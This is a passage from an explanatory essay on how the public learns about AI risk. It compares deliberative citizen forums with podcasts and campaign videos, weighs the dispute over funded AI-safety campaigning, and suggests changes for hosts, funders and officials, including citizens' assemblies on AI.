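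Those demands closely resemble what Rutgers found among people who hadn't studied the subject, though the comparison is rough because the groups, countries and questions were all different. The wish for human control didn't fade as people learned more, which suggests that it doesn't come mainly from ignorance. Deliberation seems to have added conditions, so that outright rejection of AI in finance became acceptance as long as people could stop it.

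Other deliberations have involved a wider range of people and covered more subjects. According to Tech Policy Press' *Public participation is essential to decide the future of AI*, 40 randomly selected Americans from 21 states met by video over eight days to discuss high-risk AI. Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes a later forum for Meta with about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey.

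One deliberation focused on an actual law, which brought participants closer to questions about how to regulate AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI Act in October 2025. The act covers algorithms that help decide things like who gets a job or a home, and the participants considered the legal duties of the companies that build and use them.

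### How a forum differs from a podcast

Participants in a deliberative forum hear arguments on both sides because someone is responsible for checking that both are included, while podcast listeners hear whatever the host and guest bring up. A good host may be as fair as any committee, but listeners choose their hosts, and someone who already fears AI can spend a year hearing only from people who agree. The forum's balance depends on who does the checking, so the choice of organiser matters a great deal.

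Participants in the Meta forum could also question the panel when an expert said something puzzling, and a rival expert was there to dispute the answer. Podcast listeners rely on the host to ask. The audience at the Harvard event could question Soares directly, but no second expert argued the other side.

Forums don't reliably get participants to explain how a proposal works. Participants often give reasons for and against it instead, and Fernbach's experiments suggest that people can do this without noticing what they don't understand. The Swiss participants came closer to explaining, because they had to word their issues so that people who hadn't attended would understand them. None of these forums is known to have asked participants to explain how a model or a rule works and then rate their understanding again.

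Podcasts and videos reach far more people than deliberative forums do. The Meta forum involved 393 Americans, while a popular video about AI gets millions of views. Deliberation can't educate a country at that scale, but officials can use it to learn what a cross-section of the public would want after some study, and compare that with an ordinary poll.

### The dispute over campaigning

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there is a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that creators are a good way to close it. The argument for this is that if a danger is serious and most people haven't thought about it, telling them is a public service. Campaigners against smoking and climate change did the same.

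By 2026, most Americans were already at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But few voters rank AI among their top issues, and the public still lacks knowledge of how it works. Campaigns that count views have little evidence that they are making AI a higher priority for voters or improving public understanding of it.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative feelings about AI. He is right that wealthy donors have spent heavily on the cause and that some of the creators are paid, but a funded claim can still be true. Sacks has also launched an AI super PAC, so it would be inconsistent for him to object to all paid persuasion. Funding also explains less of the public mood than he suggests. Concern in Pew's surveys jumped by 2023, before most of the creator programmes existed, and it is about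 as high in Italy and Brazil as in the United States.

Another complaint is that warnings about AI risk encourage violence. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed "doomer" rhetoric after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, and an account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A post about a book doesn't show that the book caused the attack, and one man's actions are weak evidence of how an audience of millions responds. Campaigners who tell people that a few named executives may kill everyone still have reason to say plainly that violence is wrong and would not help.

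Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects to both camps. Hickok told the newspaper that the money pouring in has polarised the field, so that policymakers either embrace AI safety or push back against it, while the effects of AI on civil rights get too little attention. Voters don't seem to have split this way yet. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, although the parties had swapped places on whether they trusted AI to act in the public interest. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments don't test Hickok's complaint about neglected harms, because they didn't measure how politicians spend their time.

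The objection to industry money is strongest on scale, because the companies' political committees can outspend the creator programmes many times over. They also have a more direct financial interest in the result. But the safety movement has financial ties to AI companies too. Two of its most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who supports the movement, sees a "real risk" that many in it are too cosy with AI companies to propose anything that would hurt them.

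These objections are better grounds for criticising particular practices, such as hiding a sponsor or titling a fictional test as if it were a real murder, than for treating all campaigning about AI as illegitimate, which none of them justifies. The same criticisms apply equally to industry advertisements.

### What hosts, funders and officials could change

Hosts could ask guests how a policy would work as well as why they want it. A guest asked "Why should we pause AI?" is likely to talk about values and fears. To judge a pause, listeners also need to hear who would inspect the data centres and what would happen to a company that refused. Nobody has tested whether asking such questions improves what listeners know.

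Hosts could also pause and ask listeners to explain something themselves, such as how a chatbot picks its next word. There is strong evidence that this makes people humbler about their understanding, and Meyers and colleagues found that even explaining something unrelated has that effect. It probably won't make listeners' politics more moderate. Humiston's result suggests that it could also make them harder to persuade, so a campaigner might avoid it, but a host who cares more about informing people than converting them might use it.

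A guest who disagrees is worth inviting, since counterarguments seemed to lower people's estimates of the risk in one small survey. Keeping the conditions a guest puts on a claim adds a few seconds to a clip, and its effect is untested. A general warning that easy explanations make people overconfident is probably not worth the airtime, because the one experiment that tested a warning video found no benefit.

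Funders who now pay for views could set aside part of a grant to measure how the videos affect viewers. A small randomised experiment on each finished video would be enough. If a video raised viewers' worry and confidence but not their knowledge, the funder could ask for a different script next time.

Funders could also work with opponents. In September 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI oversight, polled 1,018 likely California voters jointly with an economist who opposed SB 1047, a state bill on AI safety. AIPI published the result as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. A joint poll is harder to dismiss for asking loaded questions, though it doesn't show whether voters understood the bill. The same arrangement would suit fact-checking a documentary or writing a quiz about its contents.

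Creators could disclose their training and past grants as well as each video's sponsor. Viewers could then judge for themselves, but no known study of AI videos has measured whether they would pay attention to these disclosures.

Several groups want governments to hold more public deliberations on AI. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent assembly in Britain. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants citizen deliberation built into international talks. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) argues that a global assembly could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI.

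Landemore would make that assembly independent of AI companies and national governments, which would answer the main objection to the forums held so far. A harder problem is that no company or country would have to obey a global assembly. The evidence supports a more modest role for assemblies, advising on how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. Officials with technical staff would then work out how to meet the assembly's aims and explain publicly how their rules do so.

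Officials should also be careful about which exercises they treat as representative of the public. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 36.6% of participants in one of its global surveys agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. The survey had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, an average of about 16 per country, and its organisers say it isn't a representative poll.

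Future assemblies could produce much better evidence at little extra cost. Organisers could give the knowledge test to the comparison group as well, ask people how sure they are of each answer, and repeat the questions six months later. They could also have participants explain how a proposed rule would work before voting on it, and publish the explanations with the result. If 70% supported a rule requiring AI models to be explainable, officials could then check how many of those supporters knew that a strict version would ban every large model on the market.
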